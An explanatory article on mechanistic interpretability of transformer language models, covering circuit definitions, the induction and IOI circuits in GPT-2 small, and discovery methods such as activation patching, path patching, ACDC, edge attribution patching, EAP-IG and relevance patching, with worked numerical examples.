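# Circuits in language models: how they are detected, how specialised they are, and how stable

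## Transformer components, tasks and the definition of a circuit

A language model is a neural network that takes a piece of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. Training adjusts millions or billions of numerical weights until the predictions are good, but the steps the model uses to make those predictions remain implicit in the weights. Mechanistic interpretability research tries to recover these steps, usually by studying circuits. A circuit is a small part of the network's computation that accounts for one behaviour, such as completing a sentence with the right name.

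Researchers have published circuits for copying, comparing years, grammatical agreement and many other narrow skills. How far these circuits describe the model itself is less settled. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, argue that a circuit also reflects the chain of estimates and cut-offs that produced it, so small changes in the data or settings can yield a very different circuit. Separating the model's influence from the method's requires a fairly exact definition of a circuit, which starts with the architecture.

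### From tokens to a prediction

Most of this research concerns decoder-only transformers, which process text from left to right and underlie assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) describes the computation. The model looks up a vector for each token in a table of embeddings. Each layer then adds an update to the vector at every position. After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by an unembedding matrix, which gives one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. A softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by the sum of the results.

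The vector that accumulates at a position in this way is called the residual stream. Two kinds of component, attention heads and multi-layer perceptron (MLP) blocks, read from it and add to it.

An attention head moves information from one position to another. At each position *t* it computes a query, and at every position *s* up to and including *t* a key and a value, all of them linear functions of the residual stream *h*. The match between query and key sets the attention weight *A*, and the head adds a weighted sum of values to the stream at *t*:

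$$A_{t,s} = \text{softmax}_s\!\left(\frac{(W_Q h_t)\cdot(W_K h_s)}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}\right), \qquad \text{output}_t = W_O \sum_{s \le t} A_{t,s}\, W_V h_s$$

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that the two halves of this formula are separable. The query and key matrices determine where the head takes information from, and the value and output matrices what information it moves.

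An MLP block works on one position at a time. It maps the stream into a wider hidden layer, applies a nonlinear function to each hidden unit (a neuron), and maps the result back, giving $W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h_t + b_1) + b_2$. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), describes a rough division of labour in which heads route and combine information across positions while MLP blocks transform it and often supply stored facts.

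### Why the model is a graph

The important word in all this is "adds". No component overwrites the stream, so its content after layer *L* is simply the embedding plus everything that any component has written so far:

$$h_L = h_0 + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\Big(\sum_{r} a_{\ell,r} + m_\ell\Big)$$

Here *a* is the output of head *r* in layer *ℓ*, and *m* is the output of that layer's MLP block. In textbook descriptions of attention, the head outputs are concatenated and then multiplied by a final matrix. Elhage and colleagues showed that this is equivalent to letting each head write separately and summing the results. Components read the stream through a normalisation step whose scale depends on the whole sum, but Barez and colleagues note that, for a fixed input, this step does little more than reweight the contributions.

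Since the input to a late component is a sum, a researcher can alter the term from one earlier component without changing the others. Each such term is an edge, and the components and edges form a directed graph. The graph has no cycles because computation only runs forward, and many of its edges skip layers. GPT-2 small, the 2019 OpenAI model used in much of this work, has 12 layers with 12 heads and one MLP block each, or 156 components. A head in its first layer can receive input only from the embedding, while a head in its last layer can receive input from 144 sources.

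The number of edges in a model depends on how each head's inputs are counted. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) counts 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small, treating the query, key and value inputs of each head as three separate destinations. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) reports 11,467 for Pythia-160M, which also has 12 layers of 12 heads. Pythia has 144 fewer edges because its MLP blocks run in parallel with the heads in the same layer and do not receive their outputs. The remaining difference of 20,880 arises because the second study counts one input per head instead of three. Five per cent of the edges is therefore a different quantity in the two studies.

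### The induction head

The best-known circuit in a language model involves only two attention heads. It continues repeated patterns by making "B" more likely after "A B … A". Rai and colleagues illustrate it with the text "Mr Dursley was thin and bold. Mr D", where the model splits the surname into the tokens "D", "urs" and "ley". Here A is "D" and B is "urs", so the correct next token is "urs".

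At the first "urs", a head in an early layer, called a previous-token head, attends to the position just before and copies its content forward. The residual stream at "urs" now encodes both the current token, "urs", and the previous token, "D". At the end of the text the current token is "D" again, and a head in a later layer, called an induction head, forms its query from that token. Its keys come from what the previous-token head wrote, so the key at each position describes the preceding token. The query therefore matches the key at "urs", and the induction head attends to that position, copies the token's identity to the final position and writes it in a form that raises the logit of "urs".

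As a graph, the circuit has edges from the embedding to the previous-token head and to the induction head's query and value inputs, an edge from the previous-token head to the induction head's key input, and an edge from the induction head to the output. The edge into the key input is decisive because it shifts the keys by one position. It is also the reason a single layer of attention is not enough. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) observes that "urs" and the second "D" share no information at first, so an earlier head has to link them.

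Elhage and colleagues found the mechanism in small models with two layers and no MLP blocks. They tested it on sequences of random tokens repeated three times, where knowing which words usually follow others doesn't help, and the heads still attended to the right places. They also noted that a second algorithm can produce the same behaviour when the residual stream contains information about position. Observing that a model continues a pattern is therefore not enough to tell which algorithm it uses.

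In larger models, the weights are much harder to analyse. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, therefore defined an induction head by its behaviour on a repeated sequence of random tokens. The head attends to the token that followed the earlier occurrence of the current one (prefix matching), and it raises the logit of the token it attends to (copying). Most later studies that count induction heads, including those that follow their appearance in training, use a similar behavioural test. Showing that the two-head wiring produces this behaviour in a large model requires separate evidence.

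### Recurring tasks and the logit difference

Searching for a circuit requires a task, meaning a set of inputs with expected outputs and a numerical measure of success. Researchers use four tasks very often, partly because even small models can do them.

- Indirect object identification, or IOI, uses prompts in which one of two names is repeated: "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right completion is "Mary", the name that occurs only once. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, traced it to a circuit of 26 attention heads in GPT-2 small.
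- Greater-than uses prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where any two digits above 32 are acceptable.
- Subject-verb agreement tests whether the model continues "The keys on the cabinet" with "are" or with "is".
- Literal copying strips induction to its core. In the version that Makou and colleagues use, the model sees five random words, a target word, ten distractors and the same five words again, and has to produce the target.

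Each prompt is paired with a corrupted version, minimally changed so that the correct answer is different or the cue is missing. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) corrupt the IOI prompt by changing the second "John" to "Mary", which makes "John" the correct completion. For agreement, they change "keys" to "key", and for greater-than, they change the starting year to one ending in 01. For literal copying, random words replace the five repeated words.

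The standard measure for IOI is the logit difference, which is the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the other name. On the prompt above, this is logit("Mary") − logit("John"), and a positive value means that the model gives "Mary" the higher probability. Because softmax exponentiates logits, the difference equals the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. Wang and colleagues measured a mean difference of 3.56 for GPT-2 small over 100,000 prompts. At that value, the correct name is about 35 times as probable as the other.

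The model preferred the right name 99.3% of the time but gave it an average probability of 49%. The two figures are compatible because the logit difference depends only on the logits of the two names. A change to the model that made both names less likely in equal proportion would not affect the logit difference. The greater-than and agreement tasks have several right answers, so Tigges and colleagues use a difference in probability for them. For greater-than, this is the total probability of the years 33 to 99 minus that of 00 to 32.

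### What the definition of a circuit leaves open

A circuit is a sparse subgraph of a model's components and edges that accounts for the model's behaviour on a task. Most authors would accept this definition, but their wording differs in ways that matter. Wang and colleagues describe a subgraph "responsible for some behavior". Tigges and colleagues require the minimal subgraph that is faithful, meaning roughly that the model behaves the same when activations outside the subgraph are corrupted. Makou and colleagues require a sparse subgraph that recovers a substantial part of the model's performance, which they acknowledge makes the result depend on the method.

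When a circuit is defined by its edges, each unit is the dependence of one component on another. Units can also be components of different sizes. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, analyse the same models once as heads and MLP blocks (between 234 and 1,188 units) and once as individual neurons (between 229,376 and 350,208). Researchers also choose whether to distinguish between token positions. Wang and colleagues treat the same head at different positions as separate units, whereas Makou and colleagues keep or drop an edge at all positions together. The IOI circuit contains no MLP blocks because Wang and colleagues looked only at heads and left all the MLP blocks in place. When they removed all the MLP blocks after the first layer, the model could no longer perform the task.

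A task also depends on researchers' choices. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) breaks a task down into a distribution of prompts, a rule that labels the correct answer and a measure of success, each of which a researcher has to choose. For IOI, Wang and colleagues generated prompts from 15 sentence templates. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reports that different templates activate distinct circuits, so it runs the search separately for each template. On that evidence, the IOI circuit may be a blend of several circuits.

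The corrupted input determines which information counts as relevant. Activation patching, the basic method of the field, replaces an internal activation with its value from another run, so it can detect only what differs between the two runs. Tigges and colleagues' corruption swaps which name occurs twice, so a component that detects only that some name is repeated would give the same output on both prompts and receive no credit. Wang and colleagues instead took their reference values from prompts with three unrelated names, none of them repeated, because an average over ordinary IOI prompts would have preserved the fact of repetition. Both choices are reasonable, but only the second can give credit to a component that detects repetition alone.

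Finally, studies differ in how much performance a circuit must recover and how they measure it. Tigges and colleagues search for the smallest circuit that reaches 80% of the full model's score. Makou and colleagues weigh the circuit's size against the change in the model's whole output distribution, and the settings they selected kept 32.9% of the edges in the smallest of their five models and 2.6% in the largest. An analyst makes several choices before finding a circuit, and none of them seems to be a property of the model. Mahale lists seven: the discovery objective, the type of ablation, the source of corrupted inputs, the evaluation metric, the size threshold, the wording of the prompts and the random seed that selects them.

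### Four questions, and the means of comparing circuits

Papers on circuits tend to conflate four questions that need different evidence. The first is which parts of the model matter for a behaviour, which researchers test by intervening on those parts. The second is what the parts do, which requires examining where a head attends and what it writes. The third is whether the parts serve only this task, which requires testing them on other tasks. The fourth is whether they stay the same, which requires repeating the analysis on other prompts, with other settings or at other points in training.

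Answering one of these questions does little to answer the others. Wang and colleagues found induction heads inside the IOI circuit, where they help to mark the repeated name. These heads matter for IOI and their function is well understood, but they are clearly not specific to that task. Li and Subramani similarly distinguish consistency (whether the same units recur across examples of a task) from specificity (whether those units differ from the ones other tasks use).

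Following a circuit through training requires checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at different points in training. Developers rarely release them, which is why so many studies use Pythia, a public suite from the research group EleutherAI. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023), in *Pythia*, trained 16 models, two at each of eight sizes from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, on public text in the same order for about 300 billion tokens. Every model has 154 checkpoints: one before training, ten at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and one at every thousandth step up to 143,000. Each step covers about 2 million tokens, so after the first thousand steps any change that takes less than 2 billion tokens can fall between two checkpoints. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) uses later additions to the suite, including models as small as 14 million parameters and nine further training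 runs with other random seeds, which help to show whether a finding holds across runs or is specific to one.

For comparing the circuits themselves, the usual measure is the Jaccard index, the number of members two sets share divided by the number that occur in either:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Identical circuits score 1 and disjoint ones score 0. Two circuits of 100 edges that share 50 score 0.33, not 0.5, because they have 150 distinct edges between them. A difference in size also lowers the score, so a circuit of 100 edges that lies entirely inside one of 400 scores 0.25.

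Two circuits also overlap by chance. If each is a random selection of a fraction *k* of all edges, they share about *k*² of the edges and together cover about 2*k* − *k*², so the expected index is about *k*/(2 − *k*). For circuits with 10% of the edges, this is 0.05. It is 0.20 for circuits as large as the one Makou and colleagues selected in Pythia-70M (32.9% of the edges) and 0.013 for circuits as large as their Pythia-1.4B one (2.6%). An index of 0.2 is therefore about what chance would produce in Pythia-70M, but about fifteen times the chance level in Pythia-1.4B.

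## Finding circuits by replacing activations

Activation patching tests whether a model's answer depends on a component by replacing the component's activation with one from another prompt and checking whether the answer changes. Attention patterns and weights suggest what a component could do, but they do not establish this dependence.

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, distinguish deleting a component from replacing its activation with one from another prompt. The prompt "The Colosseum is in" is in English, names a landmark and calls for a location. Deleting a component that handles any of this information could spoil the answer "Rome". Replacing the component's activation with its value on "The Louvre is in" changes only the landmark. If the second prompt is "Il Colosseo è dentro", the same experiment finds the components that register the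 language.

### Three runs and a normalised effect

The basic procedure takes three passes through the model.

1. Run the model on the clean prompt and record the logits.
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt, record the logits and save the activations.
3. Run it on the clean prompt again, but overwrite the output of one component with the value saved in step 2. Every later component computes its output from the altered residual stream.

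Repeating the third step for each component shows where the relevant information is. For example, changing the second "John" to "Mary" corrupts the IOI prompt "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". The logits below are invented for illustration.

| Run | Logit of "Mary" | Logit of "John" | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 15.0 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| Corrupted | 12.0 | 15.0 | −3.0 |
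| Clean, with one head's corrupted output | 14.0 | 12.5 | 1.5 |
| Corrupted, with the same head's clean output | 12.2 | 14.6 | −2.4 |

The patch in the third row lowers the logit difference (LD) from 3.0 to 1.5. To make results comparable across prompts and models, researchers divide the change by the full gap between the clean and corrupted runs:

$$\text{effect} = \frac{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{patched}}}{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}} = \frac{3.0 - 1.5}{3.0 - (-3.0)} = 0.25$$

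A value of 0 means the patch made no difference, and 1 means it turned the clean result fully into the corrupted one. The value is negative if the head had been making the right answer less likely.

A patch can also have a large effect because it damages the model. A patch that damaged the model so much that both names had equal logits would score 0.5 here. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise checking the individual logits. In the example, the logit for "Mary" falls and the logit for "John" rises, which looks more like redirection than damage. They still prefer the logit difference to probabilities, because adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started.

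### Noising and denoising

Putting a corrupted activation into a clean run, as in the third row, is called noising. It tests whether the clean activation was necessary. Denoising puts a clean activation into a corrupted run and tests whether that activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour. For denoising, the normalised effect is the share of the gap recovered, which in the fourth row is (−2.4 + 3.0)/6.0, or 0.1.

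The same head scores 0.25 in one direction and 0.1 in the other because the rest of the model starts from clean information during noising and from corrupted information during denoising. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the effect with two small circuits, in which a component C combines the outputs of A and B. A value of 1 is clean and 0 is corrupted, so the behaviour is intact when C outputs 1.

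| Circuit | Noising A alone | Denoising A alone |
|---|---|---|
| C = A AND B | 0 AND 1 = 0, the behaviour breaks | 1 AND 0 = 0, nothing is restored |
| C = A OR B | 0 OR 1 = 1, the behaviour survives | 1 OR 0 = 1, the behaviour returns |

The results for B are the same by symmetry, so noising one component at a time finds only the two inputs of the AND, while denoising finds only the two inputs of the OR. Transformers contain approximations of both gates. An induction head resembles an AND because it needs information from both the previous-token head and the current token. Several heads that copy the same name resemble an OR.

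*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) generalises the point to circuits built from AND, OR and ADDER gates, the last of which sum their inputs. Noising recovers complete AND and ADDER gates, and denoising recovers complete OR and ADDER gates. Most discovery methods rely on noising, so they are most likely to miss redundant parts.

Even a successful denoising experiment may identify only a cross-section of the circuit, through which all the relevant information passes. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" using one head, which copies "Nobel" to the next position, and one neuron, which reads both words and raises the logit of "Prize". Restoring only the neuron's clean activation restores the answer, because that activation already reflects the head's output.

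### Zero, mean and resample ablation

Researchers can also remove a component's information without a matched pair of prompts. Zero ablation sets the activation to zero. Mean ablation sets it to an average over many inputs, which removes what varies between them but keeps what they share. Resample ablation sets it to the component's value on another input, so noising is a form of resample ablation.

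Zero is an arbitrary replacement value, although it looks neutral. Wang and colleagues found that zero ablation gave noisy results in GPT-2 small, perhaps because later components rely on the average activation as a constant offset. They used mean ablation instead, with a separate average for each sentence template so that each position kept its grammatical role. *reward-lens* (2026) describes a software library for analysing the models that score answers during training. The library uses noising by default and zero ablation only when no contrasting input exists.

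Mean ablation has a related weakness, since the average of many activations may be a value the model never produces on real input. Resampled values do come from real inputs, but combining them with activations from a different prompt can still create an unusual state.

### Path patching

Patching a component's output changes the input of everything after it. An early head could matter for the answer because it writes to the output directly, because it feeds one later head, or both. Path patching separates these routes. In Wang and colleagues' version, a researcher chooses a sender, such as one attention head, and a receiver, such as the query input of a later head.

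1. Run the model on the original prompt and on the altered prompt, and save the activations of both runs.
2. Run it on the original prompt with the sender set to its altered value and all other heads held at their original values. Let the MLP blocks recompute.
3. Save the value that the receiver would take in this run.
4. Run the original prompt once more with only the receiver set to that saved value, let everything after it recompute, and measure the logit difference.

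Step 2 freezes the other heads, so the altered information can reach the receiver only through the residual stream and the MLP blocks. The fourth run then measures how much that route affects the answer.

*Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod et al., 2023) extended the method to any set of paths from input to output. To test a hypothesis about which paths are important, researchers replace the values on all the other paths with values from a different input. If the hypothesis is right, the output should hardly change.

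They applied this test to the induction circuit in a two-layer attention-only model with eight heads per layer. On their scale, 0% means a hypothesis does no better than treating the two induction heads as irrelevant, and 100% means it reproduces the model's loss on every token. The textbook wiring, with direct paths to the queries and values and a previous-token head feeding the keys, scored 28.2%. Adding paths through first-layer heads that attend to their own position raised this to 48.6%. The score for the key input alone rose only from about 53% to 56%, which suggests that the heads match more of the preceding text than a single token. The simple account of induction is correct, but on ordinary web text it leaves out more than two thirds of what these heads contribute, and the extended version leaves out about half.

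### The IOI circuit in GPT-2 small

Wang and colleagues developed path patching to trace the IOI circuit backwards from the output. They first patched the direct path from every head at the final position to the logits, and found three heads that strongly support the right name and two that oppose it. They then searched for heads that affect the queries of those three, then for heads that affect the values of the newly found heads, and so on towards the input. At each stage they also examined where the heads attend and what they write.

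The table lists the resulting classes roughly in the order they act on "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". Head 9.6 is head 6 in layer 9, counting from zero.

| Class | Heads | Position | Function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | 2.2, 4.11 | "and" | Record that the preceding token was "John" |
| Duplicate-token heads | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | second "John" | Attend to the first "John" and write its position |
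| Induction heads | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | second "John" | Attend to "and", using the previous-token heads' output, and mark the same repetition |
| S-inhibition heads | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | final "to" | Attend to the second "John" and turn the name movers away from that name |
| Name movers | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | final "to" | Attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name movers | 10.7, 11.10 | final "to" | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
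| Backup name movers | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | final "to" | Take over when the name movers are ablated |

The S in "S-inhibition" stands for the subject, here "John". In effect, the circuit finds the repeated name, suppresses it and copies the other name.

The evidence is strongest for the later classes of heads. When Wang and colleagues passed name tokens through the value and output matrices of the name movers, the same name was among the top five predictions more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. For the S-inhibition heads, they built prompts that reversed the position of the first "John", the identity of the repeated name, or both. Patching in the heads' outputs from prompts with both reversed changed the logit difference from 3.55 to −3.16, so the wrong name's logit was now higher by almost as much as the right name's had been.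 Position had more than twice the influence of identity. Wang and colleagues did not check the weights of the duplicate-token heads, so the account of those heads rests on attention patterns and patching alone.

The circuit has 26 of the model's 144 heads, or 18%. Wang and colleagues also count each head only at the token positions where it acts, which makes the circuit 1.1% of all pairs of head and token position. Mean-ablating every head outside the circuit reduced the logit difference from 3.56 in the full model to 3.10, which gives the reported faithfulness of 87%.

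### ACDC: an automatic search

Tracing a circuit by hand takes a lot of time and judgement. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated the search for edges with an algorithm called ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery). Its inputs are a graph of the model, a set of prompts, a corrupted version of each prompt and a threshold τ.

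1. Start with the full graph as the current subgraph *H*, and sort the components from the output back to the input.
2. Take the next component in this order and go through its incoming edges one at a time, beginning with those from later layers.
3. Remove an edge provisionally by giving it its value on the corrupted prompt. Edges pruned earlier keep their corrupted values too.
4. Measure how far the output of this reduced graph, *H*′, lies from that of the full model *G*.
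5. If the distance has grown by less than τ, prune the edge for good. Otherwise restore it.
6. Continue until every edge of every remaining component has had its test. The edges that are left form the circuit.

The distance in step 4 is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two distributions over the next token, averaged over the prompts. For a full model that assigns probability *P*(*v*) to token *v* and a subgraph that assigns *Q*(*v*), the divergence and the pruning rule are

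$$D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_v P(v)\log\frac{P(v)}{Q(v)}, \qquad D_{\text{KL}}(G \,\|\, H') - D_{\text{KL}}(G \,\|\, H) < \tau$$

The divergence is zero only when the two distributions are identical. A search that maximises the logit difference can improve its score by dropping components that oppose the right answer, and end with a circuit that does the task better than the model. When Conmy and colleagues had an early version of ACDC maximise the logit difference on IOI, it fluctuated between 1.5 and 5.0 within a single run.

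### How well ACDC recovers known circuits

On the greater-than task, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges in GPT-2 small. Researchers had already identified all 68 by hand, and these edges covered all five types of component in the published circuit. On IOI, with a threshold of 0.0575, ACDC found nine heads, all among the 26 in Wang and colleagues' circuit.

These results each come from a single, favourable setting. For a broader measure, Conmy and colleagues varied the threshold and scored how well ACDC separated the edges of the published circuit from all the others, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. With KL divergence and corrupted activations, ACDC scored 0.98 on a task of completing Python documentation, 0.87 on IOI and 0.85 on greater-than. When it optimised each task's own measure of success instead of KL divergence, the greater-than score fell to 0.46, although that measure had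 produced the 68-edge circuit. Using zeros instead of corrupted activations reduced the IOI score from 0.87 to 0.54. But on two small transformers compiled from known programs, zeros recovered the circuit perfectly and corrupted activations did poorly.

The published circuits are also an imperfect standard. For IOI, Conmy and colleagues had to turn Wang and colleagues' classes of heads into a list of edges. They connected every head in one class to every head in the next, which gave 1,041 edges, probably including some that have no effect.

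The documentation task shows how much the settings matter. In this task, a four-layer model predicts the name of the next function argument. An earlier manual analysis had proposed a circuit for the task.

| Circuit | Edges | KL divergence | Mean logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 1,377 | 0 | 0.48 |
| Manual circuit | 37 | 1.1 | −1.6 |
| ACDC on KL divergence, τ = 0.095 | 34 | 1.2 | −1.7 |
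| ACDC on KL divergence, τ = 0.005 | 258 | 0.33 | 0.58 |
| ACDC on logit difference, τ = 0.067 | 98 | 0.67 | 0.32 |
| The same, with zero ablation | 177 | 3.35 | −2.9 |

ACDC succeeded in the sense that its 34-edge circuit closely matches the manual one. But both circuits have a negative logit difference, which means they favour a wrong name on average, whereas the full model favours the right one. Agreement with a published circuit is therefore weak evidence that either circuit can do the task.

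Lowering the threshold recovers more of the mechanism but also includes more edges that are hard to explain. On IOI, a threshold of 0.004 produced a circuit with 443 edges. It included the negative name movers, which the higher threshold had missed, but also several heads that Wang and colleagues had not described.

The order in which ACDC tests edges matters because each decision depends on the edges already pruned. Conmy and colleagues built a one-layer transformer in which two heads feed an OR gate. ACDC tests one head's edge first and prunes it because the other head is enough. The other head's edge is then necessary, so ACDC keeps it. The resulting circuit contains only one of two equivalent inputs, and which one depends on the search order. Redundant heads in a real model could produce the same outcome. On an induction task, Conmy and colleagues got better circuits by testing the heads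 of a layer in ascending order instead of their usual descending order.

ACDC is also slow because it tests each edge separately. The nine-head IOI search took eight minutes on one high-end graphics processor, without separating queries, keys and values, while searches that kept more than a tenth of the edges sometimes took several hours. Gradient methods approximate the effects of all edges at once and are much faster, but *CircuitKIT* (2026), a toolkit that covers both kinds of method, notes that ACDC avoids their linear approximation. Researchers still use ACDC on models of moderate size for that reason.

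### One decision for every token position

Standard ACDC includes an edge in the circuit at every token position or at none. Wang and colleagues' circuit was more specific, including a duplicate-token head only at the second "John". In the documentation task, one head performs different functions at two positions, which researchers could distinguish by manual analysis but not with ACDC.

Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, identify two errors that pooling positions can cause. If an edge raises the logit difference by 2.0 at one position and lowers it by 1.9 at another, its total is 0.1, and a search may discard it even though it matters at both. An edge with a small effect at many positions can also outrank one with a large effect at a single position. To estimate how common these errors are, they ranked the edges of GPT-2 small on IOI with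 and without each kind of pooling. Cancellation changed 17.1% of the edges in the top 1%, and overrating widespread small effects changed 17.5%. Repeating the ranking on different samples of prompts changed less than 4%.

They address this by treating each component at each position as a separate unit. The graph then needs edges between positions, which only attention can provide. For every head, they connect the keys and values at earlier positions to the head's output at the current position, and score these connections separately from the query. Such a circuit can show both that a head matters at the second "John" and which earlier token it draws on.

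Prompts of different lengths complicate this, because the fifth token may be a name in one sentence and a verb in another. Haklay and colleagues solve this with a schema that divides each prompt into labelled spans. For example, "war" fills the subject span in "The war lasted from 1453 to 14", and "Black Plague", which has more tokens, can fill it in another prompt. The method adds up the scores within each span and averages them over prompts. A language model can write and apply the schema, and it does better when told which tokens most affect the analysed model's answer. On the greater-than task, that information led it to split the starting year into its first two and last two digits, as human designers had done, instead of treating all four as one span.

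In GPT-2 small and the much larger Llama-3-8B, position-aware circuits matched the full model's answers at much smaller sizes than circuits that ignored position. But the analyst must also choose the schema, which requires the same spans in the same order in every prompt, so sentences with different structures need separate analyses. Pooling positions remains common. Makou and colleagues pool them, and therefore limit their conclusions about specialisation to components and edges, leaving open whether the same edges serve different functions at different positions.

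## Estimating every connection's importance from gradients

Testing edges one at a time quickly becomes impractical. According to Méloux and colleagues, exact scoring takes two forward passes per edge and prompt pair, so scoring the 32,491 edges of GPT-2 small on 1,000 pairs takes about 65 million passes. Saving the clean runs would roughly halve that. Larger models have many more edges, and each pass requires more computation. Makou and colleagues count seven times as many edges in Pythia-410M as in Pythia-160M, which has half as many layers.

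One backward pass gives the gradient of the output with respect to every internal activation, which measures how sensitive the output is to a small change in each one. These gradients are enough to estimate the effect of every edge at once, without testing each edge separately.

### Edge attribution patching

Take an edge from component *u* to component *v*. Let *z* be the output of *u* on the clean prompt, *z*′ its output on the corrupted prompt, and *M* the measure of success, such as the logit difference. Patching the edge changes the input of *v* by *z*′ − *z*. A first-order Taylor expansion approximates the result with a straight line:

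$$M_{\text{patched}} \approx M_{\text{clean}} + (z'_u - z_u)^\top \nabla_v M \quad\Rightarrow\quad \text{score}(u \to v) = (z_u - z'_u)^\top \nabla_v M$$

Here ∇ᵥ*M* is the gradient of *M* with respect to the input of *v* in the clean run. The score estimates how much *M* falls when the edge carries corrupted information, so a positive score means the edge supports the right answer. The input of *v* is a sum, so all edges into *v* share the same gradient, and their scores differ only because their activation differences do.

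Syed, Rager and Conmy called this edge attribution patching (EAP) in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023). It needs two forward passes and one backward pass per prompt pair. On two of three tasks, EAP separated the edges of the published circuit from other edges better than ACDC did. Its scores were less accurate as estimates of the exact effects. On the task of completing Python documentation, they explained only 27% of the variance in the exact effects and were about twice as large.

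EAP's straight-line approximation can underestimate or overestimate an edge's effect. Suppose *M* depends on a single activation *x*, with *M*(*x*) = min(*x*, 1), so it rises until *x* = 1 and is flat afterwards. If the clean value is 2 and the corrupted value is 0, patching lowers *M* from 1 to 0, but the gradient at 2 is zero, so EAP gives the edge a score of 2 × 0 = 0. If the clean value is 0.5 and the corrupted value is 2, *M* rises by only 0.5, but EAP predicts a rise of 1.5. Syed and colleagues found this second pattern in the edges with the largest scores, where the curve flattened between the clean and corrupted values.

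EAP also fails with KL divergence, the measure that worked best for ACDC. The unpatched model's divergence from itself is zero, the lowest possible value, so the gradient is zero, which makes every score zero.

### Averaging the gradient along a path

Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, addressed both problems with EAP-IG, where IG stands for integrated gradients. The method blends the clean and corrupted prompts and averages the gradient over the blends. If *x* and *x*′ are the embeddings of the two prompts, the score is

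$$\text{score}_{\text{IG}}(u \to v) = (z_u - z'_u)^\top\, \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_v M\!\left(x' + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - x')\right)$$

In the example with a clean value of 2 and a corrupted value of 0, five steps evaluate the gradient at 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0. The gradients are 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.4, so the score is 2 × 0.4 = 0.8. With more steps, the score approaches the true value of 1. Hanna and colleagues settled on *m* = 5 steps, which makes the method take about five times as much computation as EAP.

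Another version blends the activations instead of the prompts and must repeat the process for each layer. Conductance-based EAP, from *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, weights the gradient at each step by how much the activation changes in that step.

Hanna and colleagues compared EAP and EAP-IG on six tasks in GPT-2 small, scoring faithfulness as 0 for the corrupted run and 1 for the full model. On subject-verb agreement, EAP's circuits were completely unfaithful until they had 1,000 edges. EAP gave too low a score to the essential edge from the embedding to the first MLP block, while EAP-IG scored it highly. On IOI, neither method's circuits scored much above 0.6 when the method used the logit difference, although circuits based on exact patching quickly passed 0.8.

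EAP-IG's scores always correlated with the effects measured by exact patching at above 0.8, more strongly than EAP's did. But its errors were not consistently smaller than EAP's, and it ranked the full set of edges less accurately. It agreed with exact patching better than EAP did only on roughly the top 50 edges, so its advantage seems to come from getting a few critical edges right.

### Relevance patching

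*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) describes relevance patching (RelP), which keeps the activation difference but replaces the gradient with coefficients from layer-wise relevance propagation. This technique passes the output backwards through the network and divides it among each layer's inputs, using rules designed to keep the total constant.

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the same calculation as an ordinary gradient through a simplified model. The attention weights and the normalisation scale are held constant for a given prompt. In an activation function of the form *x*·σ(*x*), σ(*x*) is fixed at its current value. Many recent models also have gated MLP blocks, which multiply two functions of the same input. Once the nonlinearity is fixed, doubling the input to such a block quadruples its output, so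 input times gradient is twice the output. RelP corrects for this by halving the gradient at these points.

The same treatment turns min(*x*, 1) into *x* times a fixed multiplier, which is 0.5 at a clean value of 2. For a corrupted value of 0, the score is 2 × 0.5 = 1, which is exactly right. Other values give less accurate scores.

| Clean and corrupted value | True drop in *M* | EAP | EAP-IG, five steps | RelP |
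|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 1 |
| 2 and 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 and 2 | −0.5 | −1.5 | −0.6 | −1.5 |

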